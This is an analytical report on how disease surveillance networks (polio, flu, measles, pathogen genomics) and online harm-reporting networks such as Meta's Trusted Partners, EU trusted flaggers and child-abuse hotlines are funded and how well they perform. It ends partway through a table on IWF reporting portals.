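The search for polio cases often starts with someone outside the health service. A family may take a paralysed child to a traditional healer or pharmacist before a clinic, so the programme trains healers, pharmacists and community volunteers to report these cases. *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) reports that volunteers in Ethiopia map migration routes, which can help a health service keep track of families who move around.

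Surveillance officers are supposed to visit the most important hospitals and clinics every week to look for cases that staff failed to report. Other designated clinics must send in a report every week even if they have seen no paralysis. These "zero reports" help a supervisor tell a clinic that had no cases from one that has stopped taking part.

When a case turns up, officers ask where the family went for help. If the child saw more than two health workers before anyone reported the paralysis, at least one of them missed a chance to report it, and the officer can train those who did. Supervisors also compare the figures for boys and girls, because some families seek care later for a daughter.

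### The laboratories

The Global Polio Laboratory Network has 144 laboratories in 91 countries. In 2023 it tested 233,437 stool samples from patients with limp paralysis, or about 117,000 patients at two samples each.

National laboratories make up the lowest tier, with regional reference laboratories above them and global specialised laboratories at the top. All 144 laboratories can grow poliovirus from a sample. Of these, 134 can also tell whether it is a wild virus, an ordinary vaccine virus or a vaccine virus that has changed, and 28 can read its genetic sequence. A country without a sequencing machine can therefore still get its samples sequenced if it has a dependable way to send them abroad.

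The WHO accredits every laboratory. Auditors visit each year, and each laboratory must correctly identify the contents of test samples. A result from an accredited laboratory in a poor country can therefore be trusted as much as one from a rich country.

The programme allows 35 days from the start of paralysis to a final positive result in countries that can do all the testing themselves:

1. The sample reaches a laboratory within 14 days.
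2. Growing the virus takes up to 7 days if the sample is positive.
3. Identifying its type takes up to 7 days.
4. Sequencing takes up to 7 days.

Countries without a full laboratory get 46 days, 11 more than countries with one. The extra days allow for international shipping, which can take two trips if the first laboratory has no sequencing machine.

### What it costs

GPEI approved a surveillance budget of $151 million for 2025, about 14% of its total budget. It allocated $83.5 million to running costs such as visits, training and transport. Another $51.9 million was for technical assistance, which mostly means staff and consultants, and only $15.9 million was for laboratories. Most of the money was therefore for reaching children and transporting their samples to laboratories.

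Afghanistan, Pakistan and Nigeria together received 49% of the budget. Nigeria received $20.8 million, while Kenya received $1.3 million. These figures exclude governments' own spending and direct payments from donors, so the full cost was higher.

### Ebola and measles

Outside polio, the network is best known for its part in Nigeria's Ebola response. In July 2014 a traveller from Liberia brought Ebola to Lagos, a city of well over ten million people. The government put a deputy manager from its polio emergency centre in charge of the response. Health workers traced almost 900 contacts and made about 18,500 visits to check on them. The outbreak ended after 20 cases and eight deaths.

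Doctors at a private hospital suspected Ebola and refused to discharge the patient, and a university laboratory in Lagos tested the first samples. Polio surveillance did not detect the outbreak, but the polio programme contributed experienced managers and a way of running an emergency response. Nigeria might have contained Ebola without them, though probably not as quickly.

Measles surveillance has drawn on the polio network more routinely. In many countries, an officer who visits a hospital to look for limp paralysis also checks for measles. The WHO modelled its measles and rubella laboratories on the polio network, including its tiers and accreditation.

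Attempts to merge polio surveillance with work on other diseases have had mixed success, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI). In 2022, routine polio surveillance in many countries moved from GPEI's budget to the WHO's general budget, as part of a broader system for monitoring several diseases. GPEI thinks the change may have made polio surveillance worse.

### How polio still spreads unseen

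Laboratories can check how well surveillance is working by comparing the genes of polioviruses. The region they compare changes at a fairly steady rate of about 1% a year. If a newly found virus differs by 1.5% or more from every known relative, it has probably been spreading undetected for at least a year and a half. Scientists call it an orphan virus.

Laboratories found 140 orphan viruses between 2022 and 2024. Eight of them had been spreading undetected for at least two and a half years. About three-quarters of the 140 were most closely related to viruses found earlier in the same country, mostly Chad, Nigeria and Yemen.

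Nigeria is on that list even though every one of its states passed both tests in 2022 and 2023. A missed case doesn't lower the share of adequate samples, because that share covers only reported cases. A district can also meet the minimum rate when part of it reports nothing. Suppose 100,000 of the 400,000 children in the invented district live in an area that armed groups control, and nobody reports cases from there. If the other 300,000 children account for all 14 cases, the district still passes with 3.5 per 100,000.

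Something similar happened in Nigeria's Borno state, where the armed group Boko Haram had cut off much of the countryside. In 2016 Nigeria found wild polio there, two years after its last known case. The virus's closest known relative dated from 2011.

The programme tries to work around insecurity by training local contacts, looking for cases among people who leave the area, and bringing paralysed children out for examination. None of this helps if the authorities block sample shipments, as they did for nine months in northern Yemen. Testing the backlog then raised the worldwide count of type 2 vaccine-derived cases for 2024 to 448, from 395 the year before, according to GPEI (2025). A reader who didn't know about the backlog might have concluded that polio was spreading faster.

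Sewage testing can find the virus before it paralyses anyone. It has its own version of the minimum-rate test, which requires at least half of a site's samples to contain some kind of enterovirus, the group that includes polio. These viruses are common in human waste, so if they rarely turn up, the site is probably in the wrong place or its samples are spoiling. In Somalia, the share of sites that passed fell from 100% in 2022 to 35.3% in 2023. Papua New Guinea reported no sites.

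Finding the virus also doesn't stop it. GPEI missed its goals of ending the spread of both wild and vaccine-derived polio by the end of 2023, according to a report by its Independent Monitoring Board (IMB, 2025). Vaccinators couldn't reach enough children, including in places where laboratories had already found the virus.

### Who decides what to look for?

National governments run polio surveillance, and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) drew up its plans with them. But an international group that includes the WHO, UNICEF, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Gates Foundation ranks the countries that need support, and a global board approves the budget. Governments may set targets higher than the global ones but not lower.

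Common targets let GPEI compare countries and stop a weak health ministry from making its figures look better by choosing an easier test. However, funding is tied to polio rather than to a country's overall burden of disease. A district where malaria kills children every week may have a well-funded system for finding a disease that has not paralysed anyone there in years. Its officers can look for other illnesses during their visits, but donors will lose their reason to pay for the visits if polio disappears.

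### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative expected to keep its surveillance budget at roughly $151 million a year until 2029. By October it planned to cut its total budget from $1.11 billion in 2025 to $786 million in 2026, and its surveillance budget outside Afghanistan and Pakistan by 34%, from $98.6 million to $64.8 million. Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025) attributes the cuts mainly to a retreat from foreign aid led by the United States. The Express Tribune's *Ending polio possible despite funding cut* reports that Germany and the United Kingdom also made cuts.

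GPEI protected laboratory testing, sample shipments, case investigations and sewage collection, but planned to reduce active visits, supervision and training in lower-risk areas. In January it had told countries to avoid holding samples back to send in batches, because this delays results, but in October it suggested batching some samples to save money.

Fifteen countries still get direct support for surveillance, and GPEI reviews their budgets every quarter. Others that used to get occasional help for fieldwork now get none, and GPEI considers them the most likely to miss the virus or find it late. It expected detection to be slower or less sensitive in some countries over the following 12 to 24 months. It also expected the drop in visits to weaken surveillance for other vaccine-preventable diseases, which suggests that polio money had been supporting that surveillance too.

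These were forecasts, and the number of polio cases alone can't show whether they were right. Fewer reported cases in 2026 could mean that polio declined or that surveillance missed more of it. The reported rate of non-polio paralysis would be more informative, because children will still develop other kinds of paralysis after a budget cut. If those reports fall sharply, surveillance has probably got worse.

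The British government has also decided to end its direct funding for GPEI, and doctors quoted in *World Polio Day* (Levin, 2026) warned that this could weaken the eradication effort worldwide. Britain will still support the WHO and Gavi, which may pay for some of the same work, but GPEI says losing money reserved for polio carries significant risks. The outcome matters to Britain too, because sewage tests in the United Kingdom, Finland, Germany, Poland and Spain have found viruses linked to a strain circulating in Nigeria and the wider region.

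Some local contacts remain in use after funding ends. Adepoju reported in November 2026 that families in northern Nigeria still phone one community organiser for help, although the polio project there finished long ago. But a call about a paralysed child helps surveillance only if an officer can still collect samples and a laboratory can still test them.

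## Who has paid for disease surveillance, and which payments lasted?

Polio surveillance shrank in 2026, while the virus was still spreading, because a few governments cut foreign aid. Other disease surveillance has had different funders. Flu companies pay the WHO every year, the Pandemic Fund pools money from many donors, Britain and the United States have each funded a laboratory network on their own, and philanthropists have helped African countries sequence viruses. Some of these payments have continued every year for more than a decade, while others stopped after a single political decision.

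### How the flu companies' bill works

Companies that make flu vaccines rely on public laboratories to find new strains. The WHO's flu network had 151 national centres in 127 countries by mid-2023. In 2011, four years after Indonesia stopped sharing its bird flu samples, WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, the WHO asks for an annual contribution from companies that use the network to make flu vaccines, antiviral drugs or diagnostic tests. This arrangement could be a model for a levy on AI companies.

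The companies together owe about $28 million a year, half of the network's running costs, which the WHO estimated at $56.5 million in 2010. The WHO spends the companies' money on preparing countries for a flu pandemic rather than on running the network, much of which governments still fund.

WHO's *Review of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2017) describes how the companies divide the bill. Each company places itself in one of 23 bands according to its average yearly flu sales, and each band has a weight. In simplified form:

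Company's payment = total bill × (company's weight ÷ sum of all companies' weights)

Suppose there are only three companies, with weights of 50, 30 and 20. They pay $14 million, $8.4 million and $5.6 million. If the smallest stops making flu products, the other two pay $17.5 million and $10.5 million, and the WHO still receives $28 million.

One company's answer therefore changes everyone else's bill, and the WHO cannot send invoices until it has enough information from all contributors. In 2015 it contacted 256 companies and institutions. Ninety replied, and 39 owed money.

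At the time of the review, the sales average covered the latest three years plus 2009, a flu pandemic year. A company that sold $100 million of flu products in each recent year and $500 million in 2009 would have had an average of $200 million. Contributors objected to the inclusion of 2009 and to bills that changed from year to year. Some companies, mostly makers of diagnostic tests, thought it unfair to pay annually for a network they rarely used, though their products still benefited from their earlier use of it.

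### Do the companies pay?

The contribution is not legally binding. If a company refuses to pay, the WHO can negotiate or threaten to embarrass it publicly, and the company's home government can pressure it. Even so, the WHO collected 97% to 99% of the money due for every year from 2013 to 2021, according to its progress report *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023). By 2026 the total had reached $350 million, according to the WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*.

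But the money often comes late. Only 52% of the 2022 contribution arrived in the year it was invoiced. Late payments in 2015 forced the WHO to hand out the next year's money in several instalments, which makes it harder for a laboratory to plan.

The companies' bill has also stayed the same, while the network's costs have probably risen. In 2016 the WHO asked the network's laboratories what they spent. Only 41 replied, 19 of them with complete figures, and together the 41 reported about $39 million in yearly costs. The WHO extrapolated this to about $122 million for the whole network. Half of that is about $61 million, more than twice what the companies pay.

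The survey was too incomplete to justify doubling the bill on its own, and part of the increase came from costs the 2010 estimate had left out, such as training and utilities. Under the framework, the contribution should change with running costs, and the framework's advisory group discussed an update in March 2023. But WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* still lists it as $28 million.

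A company that receives samples of potential pandemic flu viruses from the network also has to sign a separate, binding contract. The company might promise the WHO part of its vaccine production in the next flu pandemic. If a manufacturer keeps refusing reasonable terms, the WHO can eventually cut off its supply of samples. These contracts now cover about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, but only 44% of 32 vaccine and antiviral manufacturers had signed one by 2022.

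These promises are untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. A government with a vaccine factory on its territory could still block exports of the doses. The 2016 reviewers recommended asking such governments to commit in advance to allowing exports.

### What the flu money bought

WHO chooses the projects, not the companies. According to WHO's spending plan for 2024–2030, *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023), WHO staff draft work plans with health ministries and other partners. Eight independent experts review the plans, and the head of WHO's emergencies programme approves them.

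The WHO spends 10% of the contribution on running the framework. It puts 30% of the rest into a reserve for the next flu pandemic and spends the other 70% on preparedness. In a full year, that comes to about $2.8 million for administration, $7.6 million for the reserve and $17.6 million for preparedness, before the WHO's general overheads. The reserve held $76.7 million in June 2023.

Laboratories and surveillance had the largest preparedness budget, at $19.4 million for 2022 and 2023. The money paid for training, laboratory quality checks and help with reporting. The WHO also helped 104 countries send 328 shipments of flu viruses or patient samples to specialised laboratories between January 2022 and June 2023. The laboratory budget was modest, since an equal split among the 43 recipient countries tracked for flu reporting would have given each about $226,000 a year.

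Of those 43 countries, 90% reported laboratory results to the WHO's flu database in 2021 and 91% did in 2022. The share reporting data on illness rose from 71% to 79%. Among countries where people had caught flu from animals, the share that sent viruses to the network fell from 80% to 57%, but there were only seven such countries in 2022, so one or two could account for most of the fall.

The WHO's strongest claim is about vaccine approval, which can delay a response even after surveillance has worked. In the 2009 flu pandemic, 21 countries eligible for vaccines through the WHO did not authorise or accept them. The framework later helped 48 countries improve their medicine regulators, and 47 of them had approved a COVID-19 vaccine by the end of June 2021. Of the 45 with adequate records, 87% approved one within 15 days of the WHO's emergency listing.

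The training probably helped, but COVID-19 gave governments a much stronger reason to hurry. The two groups of countries also differ, and the WHO gives no figures for comparable countries that received no training. Individual accounts provide some evidence that the training helped. The head of Egypt's drug authority, for example, says the WHO's help under the framework was key to its becoming the first in Africa to meet an international standard for regulating both vaccines and medicines.

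By 2026 the contribution had supported work in 86 countries. *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* (2026) describes it as limited money that supplements other funding, so improvements in those countries cannot be credited to it alone.

### The Pandemic Fund

The World Bank hosts the Pandemic Fund, which gives grants to low- and middle-income countries for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. It has awarded far more money than the flu contribution has raised:

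| Round | Grants |
|---|---|
| First, 2023 | $338 million |
| Second, 2024 | $547 million |
| Third, February 2026 | $499.6 million |
| Total | About $1.4 billion |

The first figure is the $885 million total for two rounds, from DevelopmentAid's *The Pandemic Fund announces third round of funding*, minus the second-round figure from the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund allocates second round of grants to boost pandemic preparedness*. The second round included $129 million that the board had approved a month early for ten countries affected by mpox.

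The Pandemic Fund (2026) reports that the three rounds support 67 projects in 128 countries. Sub-Saharan Africa received 44% of the money. The Fund also reports that 79% of single-country grants went to countries with low or lower-middle incomes.

The Fund often describes its portfolio as worth $11.5 billion, but only about 12% of that is its own grants. Recipient countries have promised another $4.0 billion, and development banks, UN agencies and other partners $6.1 billion. Some of this co-financing might have gone to the same work without the Fund's grants. Suppose a development bank has already planned a $50 million laboratory loan, and the country then lists it as co-financing for a $10 million grant. The project is worth $60 million, but the grant has added only $10 million.

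Co-financing can still be useful. A government that has put its own money into a laboratory may be more willing to keep paying for it, and the Fund says its system reduces duplication between donors. But measuring how much extra money a grant attracts would require knowing what each partner would have spent without it.

Governments apply for grants, and a board that includes both donor and recipient governments chooses among the applications. Competition favours countries with enough staff to write a good application. Countries asked for more than six times what the Fund had, and as a result many received less than they requested or nothing.

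The Pandemic Fund is trying to correct this with a round for high-risk countries that had not yet received support, many of them in fragile situations. The Fund sets aside an amount for each eligible country and accepts applications over a year instead of by a single deadline. The round is open until 31 March 2027 and offers three-year grants, according to fundsforNGOs.

The results published so far come from the Fund itself, which collected them when most first-round projects were about halfway through and second-round projects were just starting. These results can show that a project has trained people or equipped a laboratory, but not yet whether the country detects outbreaks sooner or who will pay the staff after the grant ends.

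### Britain's Fleming Fund

The Fleming Fund supported surveillance of drug-resistant infections, covering both human and animal health. Britain launched it in 2015 with £265 million, as CIDRAP reports, and invested £475 million over the following decade. The money came from the British health department's aid budget.

The Fleming Fund says it worked in 23 African and Asian countries and brought changes to more than 250 laboratories. It paid for equipment, training and systems for sharing data. One part of the programme, led by a Danish university, sequenced 18,500 bacterial genomes from 17 African countries, according to the fund's *Going into battle*. Too little testing can produce inflated resistance rates, which more testing should help correct.

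The best available evidence that the Fund caused improvements comes from its evaluators. Itad (2026) reports that a team analysed governments' self-assessments of their work on drug resistance from 2019 to 2024 and found that the Fund had a "transformative effect" on the countries it supported.

A rise in scores is not enough to prove that the Fund caused the improvement. For example, if supported countries improved from 40 to 60 points while similar countries without support improved from 42 to 54, the Fund's effect would look more like 8 points than 20, because the other countries gained 12 without the money. Even 8 would be too high if Britain had chosen countries that were already about to improve.

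The governments also graded themselves, and years of work with foreign advisers may have taught them which answers score well. The data end in 2024, before Britain withdrew its support, so they cannot show which improvements lasted after that.

In September 2025 the British health minister Gillian Merron told Parliament that the Fleming Fund would close because Britain was cutting foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. She attributed the cut to security and defence needs and did not suggest that the programme had failed (Merron, 2025, *Fleming Fund*). Support was due to end in early 2026.

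A review by the Fleming Fund found that existing laboratories mainly needed reliable funding for supplies, maintenance and staff time. Suppose a donor buys a laboratory a $100,000 machine that costs $40,000 a year to run. Over five years, the running costs total $200,000, twice the price of the machine. If the donor then leaves, the laboratory needs to find $40,000 a year to keep using it.

The review also says that functioning laboratories, trained people and data-sharing routines remain and could support later programmes. In guidance on the transition, the Fleming Fund expected some countries to have good prospects of continuing and others to lose particular activities. Countries are probably much more likely to succeed if their health ministries had begun to pay running costs before the British money stopped.

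### A measles network with one donor

The WHO's measles and rubella network cost much less. Its approximately 760 laboratories tested about 500,000 samples a year, and the United States provided all of the network's roughly $8 million in annual funding, according to Swissinfo. That is only $16 per sample, so national governments probably paid for much of the staff and equipment.

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. Withdrawal requires a year's notice, but the order removed American funding from the network, according to CSIS's *A Quarter-Century of Disease Prevention Efforts at Risk*. Health Policy Watch's *Measles Vaccination, Disease Surveillance and Labs Hit Hardest by US Budget Cuts* reports that the WHO's director-general warned that the network faced "imminent shutdown".

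The sum was small for an international programme. The average Pandemic Fund project receives more than $20 million, enough to run the measles network for two and a half years. But no other donor had a duty to cover the sum, and the WHO had little money it could move to measles. The United States had been its biggest donor, and the WHO estimated in a 2025 finance report that it was still $317 million short of paying that year's salaries. It was also relying more heavily on donations reserved for particular purposes, which it could not simply redirect.

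The WHO Foundation, a charity that raises money for the WHO's work, began an emergency appeal for the network, according to Pharmaceutical Executive. An appeal can prevent an immediate closure, but it is a poor way to fund tests that laboratories have to run every week. Counting open laboratories would understate the damage, because some national laboratories could continue with their own governments' money while losing the training, quality checks or supplies that the network provided.

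Measles outbreaks are not good evidence of the cut's effects either. A Texas outbreak had already infected at least 124 people when Swissinfo described the threat to the network in early 2025, which was too soon for the loss of laboratory funding to have caused it. In *Many Countries Eliminated Measles*, Venkat attributes the later worldwide resurgence to falling vaccination rates as well as funding cuts.

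### Sequencing in Africa

In 2019 the Gates Foundation began helping the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, create the Africa Pathogen Genomics Initiative. At the time, only seven African countries could sequence pathogens themselves, according to the Gates Foundation. Others sent samples overseas and often received the results too late to use them.

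The programme launched in 2020 with $100 million (Devex, *100M genomic sequencing initiative launches in Africa*). The American company Illumina has also given sequencing machines, chemicals and training. These gifts are valuable, but they can also turn laboratories into customers, because a laboratory usually has to buy chemicals that work with its machine.

Africa CDC coordinates the work, and national public health institutes do most of the sequencing. Stronger laboratories serve as hubs for countries with less capacity. The programme has trained about 1,000 people from 53 countries, according to Africa CDC slides (2025). Scientists have since used the capacity built for COVID-19 to study Ebola, Marburg virus and cholera, and to discover a new form of mpox.

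By November 2025, 46 African countries could do at least basic sequencing in their public health laboratories, Africa CDC (2025) reported. That was 39 more than in 2019, but short of the agency's goal of equipping all 55 national institutes by the end of 2025, which appears in EU-Africa Chamber of Commerce's *Renewed Commitment to Strengthen Public Health Surveillance and Address Disease Outbreaks*. The count also does not show how many countries sequence every week. (The GHS Index's count of 48 countries probably uses a different definition.)

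COVID-19 would have increased sequencing even without the programme. Worldwide, the number of countries able to sequence rose from 105 to 150 after the pandemic began, according to the WHO's flu plan. African countries probably account for much of that rise, as you would expect if the programme worked. But they also had the most room to grow, since many countries elsewhere could already sequence.

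Other donors were working in many of the same places. *Strengthening microbial genomics capacity in Africa for epidemic preparedness* (AFROSCREEN consortium, 2026) describes a separate programme that bought equipment and trained staff in 13 countries. The Fleming Fund's sequencing project covered 17. If all three programmes helped the same country, each could count it as a success, and adding up their totals would count that country three times.

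A project backed by the Mastercard Foundation offers more direct evidence of cause. It bought and installed sequencing machines in five countries that had no sequencing capacity, and trained people to use them. All five countries had sequenced genomes by the end of the project, according to the African Society for Laboratory Medicine (ASLM, 2026). The foundation's support clearly allowed them to produce their first sequences when they did, although another donor might eventually have bought the machines.

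The project also supplied 23 countries with chemicals for tests and sequencing. It had expected 19 of them to sequence 8,400 genomes with its support, but the countries sequenced almost 33,000 by also using other resources. ASLM sees this as a sign that the project attracted more support. But if the project's own supplies were enough for about 8,400 genomes, they account for about a quarter of the total. The other donors might have paid for the rest anyway.

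How much of this capacity survives may depend on supplies of chemicals and spare parts. In March 2026 Africa CDC, ASLM and PFSCM, a non-profit that buys medical supplies, trained people to forecast demand and manage suppliers. PFSCM's *Strengthening Africa’s genomic surveillance* argues that supply chains need to be central to the next stage. Countries that ordered together might get lower prices.

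The programme is also gaining funders. The European Union is helping to pay for a project that began monitoring wastewater in large African cities in mid-2026, according to Duke-NUS's *Africa PGI launches the WASTEWISE project*. Africa CDC has launched its own platform for sharing genetic data, so countries can use each other's results without depending on a foreign database. Both make the work less dependent on one foundation, though most of the money identified here still comes from outside Africa.

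### Comparing the ways of paying

The judgements about independence, control and durability in this table are approximate, partly because the programmes publish different kinds of information.

| Programme | Scale | Independence from the payer | Local control | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu contribution | $28 million a year | High: companies influence the formula but do not approve projects | Medium: ministries help plan, the WHO approves | High: companies have paid nearly all of it since 2013, though often late |
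| Pandemic Fund | $1.4 billion in grants over three rounds | Medium: donors share control but must keep giving | Medium to high: governments propose projects, the board chooses | Unknown: many projects are still running |
| Fleming Fund | £475 million over about ten years | Low: Britain could close it alone | Medium: local partners ran projects within British priorities | Low for funding, mixed for laboratories |
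| Measles network | About $8 million a year | Low: the United States could stop the money alone | Medium: national laboratories tested samples, the WHO coordinated | Low for funding, unclear for laboratories |
| Africa Pathogen Genomics Initiative | $100 million at launch, plus equipment | Medium: donors choose what to support, Africa CDC coordinates | High: a regional agency and national institutes lead | Promising, but running costs are a risk |

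Having several donors makes a programme less likely to lose all its funding, but it doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of leaving each year. A programme with one donor has a 65% chance of losing it within ten years. With ten equal donors who decide independently, the chance of losing them all is about 1%, but the average loss would still be 65% of the funding unless the programme found replacements.

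Donors also tend to cut funding together. The United States, Germany and Britain all reduced support for polio programs at about the same time, and pressure on aid budgets could affect the Pandemic Fund in the same way.

The flu contribution avoids part of this problem because its formula spreads the bill across the remaining companies when one leaves the market. Flu companies also have a commercial reason to keep the network working, whereas British voters may never notice that a laboratory in Malawi has run out of chemicals. Nobody has shown whether the formula or the commercial motive matters more, or how much companies pay simply to protect their reputations.

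The same commercial interest limits what the contribution can cover, because flu companies have little reason to pay for measles or Ebola surveillance. Their $28 million is also small compared with a Pandemic Fund round. New technology could weaken the arrangement, because a company that can design a vaccine from a published genetic sequence may have less need for the virus samples that require a binding contract. The 2016 reviewers warned that the framework needed clearer rules on genetic sequences.

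## How have networks of local monitors worked online?

A local monitor is a person or organisation that watches for harm in its own language or country and reports it to those who can act. Polio programmes train healers and volunteers to do this. Charities, child-protection hotlines, copyright groups and government security teams do it online, reporting harm to companies that may have nobody nearby to notice it. Four networks of these monitors have kept records of what happened to their reports, though some records are much better than others.

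### Meta's Trusted Partners

Meta selects organisations as Trusted Partners, which can report dangerous posts and accounts on Facebook and Instagram through a channel closed to ordinary users. In February 2023 the programme had 465 partners and covered 122 countries. Partners report death threats, hacked accounts, false accusations and incitement to violence. Meta does not pay them for this work.

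A partner emails a report from an address that Meta has approved, or files it in the app through a staff member's personal account. A Meta team that works around the clock ranks the reports by urgency. It brings in a native speaker if a post isn't in English, and may pass borderline cases to the people who write Meta's rules. Meta then decides what to do and is supposed to tell the partner. Partners have no dashboard for tracking their reports, and only Meta knows the full list of partners.

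Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023) is a critical review of the programme. Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, is a partner and has received money from Meta. It interviewed or surveyed 24 partners, about 5% of the total, from every major region. Meta agreed to a joint review but later pulled out and declined to tell other partners about the study, so Internews could approach only organisations it already knew. Dissatisfied partners may also have been keener to take part.

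Almost all of these partners had at some point waited more than a month for an answer, and more than a third had waited several months. In June 2022 Internews itself reported posts that incited violence against LGBT people. Meta replied 232 days later that the posts did not break its rules. Another partner reported posts that falsely accused a man of belonging to the terrorist group ISIS. According to the partner, Meta removed the posts only after he was killed. Nobody has shown that the posts led to the killing.

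Partners in Ethiopia said they regularly waited weeks or months for answers to reports about the war in Tigray. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, partners there began to get answers faster, usually within 24 to 72 hours. Partners in both countries sent similar kinds of reports through the same channel, so Internews concluded that Meta had given Ukraine more resources. Meta would not say how many people worked full-time on the programme.

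Outside Ukraine, the partners with the best experiences often bypassed the official channel and messaged someone they knew at Meta on WhatsApp or Signal. Partners without a contact at Meta had only the official channel. Meta answered one partner's reports much faster after appointing a new contact for that partner's country.

### What has changed at Meta?

Meta has since published some of the figures that Internews had asked for, after a case in Haiti. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a video of people trying to break into a police cell to reach a suspected gang member, with a call for lynching. A partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended that the company examine how well it responded to partners. The results appear in Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*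 (2025):

| Measure | April–June 2022 | April–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and accounts reported | 11,800 | 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final reply | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Items sent to Meta's rule-writers | More than 40 | More than 600 |

In the first of these periods, when the median response time was about one day, Internews sent the report that took 232 days to be answered. Both figures can be right. Suppose a channel receives 100 reports and answers 60 within a day, 21 more within five days and the last 19 after six months. Its results would look like Meta's in 2024. If all 19 late answers went to one country, partners there would reasonably call the channel broken.

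Meta also reports improvements by region, but its regions are whole continents, so Ethiopia's results can't be separated from the rest of Africa's. Meta counts a case as resolved even if it decides to do nothing. It does not say what share of reports led it to remove a post or restore an account, so the figures show faster answers but not whether Meta acted more often.

### The EU's trusted flaggers

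Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, national regulators can give monitoring organisations the status of trusted flagger, and online platforms must give priority to their notices about illegal content. An applicant must be based in the EU, show expertise in finding illegal content, work accurately and be independent of the platforms. The status applies across the EU.

The platform still decides whether the content is illegal and whether to remove it, and the law sets no fixed deadline for these decisions. Flaggers must publish a report each year on the notices they sent and how the platforms responded.

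By about the middle of 2025, only 13 of the 27 EU member states had named a trusted flagger, according to Agence Europe's *"Trusted flaggers" to regulate online content under DSA regulation still missing*. By April 2026, the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* listed 71 flaggers in 21 states. Italy had ten, and Austria and France had eight each. Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Poland and Spain had none. A flagger in Italy may report a Polish post, but it needs someone who can read Polish.

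Trusted flagger status brings no funding, which may help explain who has it. Of the 71 flaggers, about a third cover scams and 23 cover intellectual property. Many of those 23 are industry groups or specialist firms with a commercial reason to do the work. Others are charities or public bodies, such as the Central Bank of Ireland, which holds the status for three years, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Trusted flaggers*.

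Early evidence shows that trusted flaggers send many notices. Better Internet for Kids' *Latest hotline trends* (2026) reports that fourteen child-protection hotlines had trusted flagger status in early 2026, and that ten of them had sent more than 15,500 notices in total. Greece's hotline forwarded 180% more reports to platforms in 2025, after gaining the status, according to INHOPE's *SafeLine 2025 Annual Report*.

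There is less evidence about what platforms do with the notices. Hungary's Internet Hotline handled 2,575 cases in 2025 and says that platforms gave its reports higher priority (NMHH's *Internet Hotline Annual Report 2025*), but it may be relying on its memory of a slower year. A better test would compare how quickly platforms acted on one organisation's notices about the same kind of content before and after the organisation gained the status.

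### Hotlines for child abuse images

INHOPE is an association of 57 hotlines in 52 countries where the public can report child sexual abuse material, whereas the American clearinghouse gets most of its AI-related reports from companies. If someone in Ireland reports an abuse image on a website hosted in Romania, an analyst at the Irish hotline checks whether it appears to be illegal. If so, the analyst enters its address in ICCAM, a shared system hosted by INTERPOL, the international police organisation. The Romanian hotline can then see the report, alert the national police and ask the hosting company to remove the image.

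Hotlines exchanged 4.78 million suspected records in 2025, about 4.5 times as many as in 2024. Bulgaria's hotline accounted for 72% of the 2025 total, so the increase does not mean that the amount of abuse material also rose 4.5-fold. INHOPE's *Protecting Safer Internet Centres* (2026) leaves Bulgaria's hotline out of some calculations as an outlier. The other hotlines exchanged about 1.3 million records.

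INHOPE's *Opening from the Executive Director* (Woolfe, 2026) reports that companies remove material after an average of 1.4 days if the hosting country has an INHOPE hotline, and 41 days if it does not. This is the strongest result any of the four networks claims, but INHOPE's own data make it hard to interpret.

INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025* says that only 10% of the web addresses in its removal records were cleared within a day, and 69% took more than a week. Even if companies removed everything else instantly, the average for those addresses must be at least 4.8 days (0.69 × 7). The 1.4-day average must come from a different set of cases, perhaps because the slower records include countries without hotlines. INHOPE also warns that hotlines record removals by hand and give this recording low priority, so the true times may be shorter.

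Opening a hotline would not necessarily cut a country's removal time from 41 days to 1.4, because countries with hotlines may also have stronger laws, better-funded police and more cooperative hosting companies. Hotlines traced suspected material to 84 countries in 2025, at least 32 of which had no INHOPE member.

European hotlines belong to national Safer Internet Centres, which also run helplines and teach online safety. The EU offers to pay half the cost of each centre, but in its latest funding round it put 14 centres on a reserve list, including 12 with active hotlines. INHOPE warned in March 2026 that several might close. In July, Child Helpline International's *A Secure Future for Safer Internet Centres Must Be A Core Element* (2026) called for emergency funding until the EU settles its next long-term budget. The EU opened a new funding round to restore coverage, with a deadline of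 1 October, according to Insafe (2026). Like the measles laboratories, these hotlines can lose much of their income through one funder's decision.

### Reporting from countries without a hotline

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which runs Britain's hotline, offers online reporting portals to countries that have no hotline. Anyone can anonymously submit a web address, and analysts in Britain assess the material under British law. If it is illegal, they have a removal notice sent to the hosting company. A local organisation, such as a charity or government agency, promotes the portal and links to it from its own website.

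The IWF's reporting portals cover many countries but receive few reports. Of the 53 portals, 51 are for individual countries or territories, with a combined population of 2.8 billion. People submitted only 8,060 reports through the portals in 2024, according to Altai Consulting's *Evaluation of IWF Reporting Portals* (2025), an independent study that the IWF and one of its funders commissioned. Britain's hotline received 156,259 reports, although some came from abroad.

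| Countries with portals, 2024 | People per report | Reports that led to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 8.0 million | 0% |
| Lower-middle-income | 1.4 million | 8% |
| Upper-middle-income | 176,000 | 24% |

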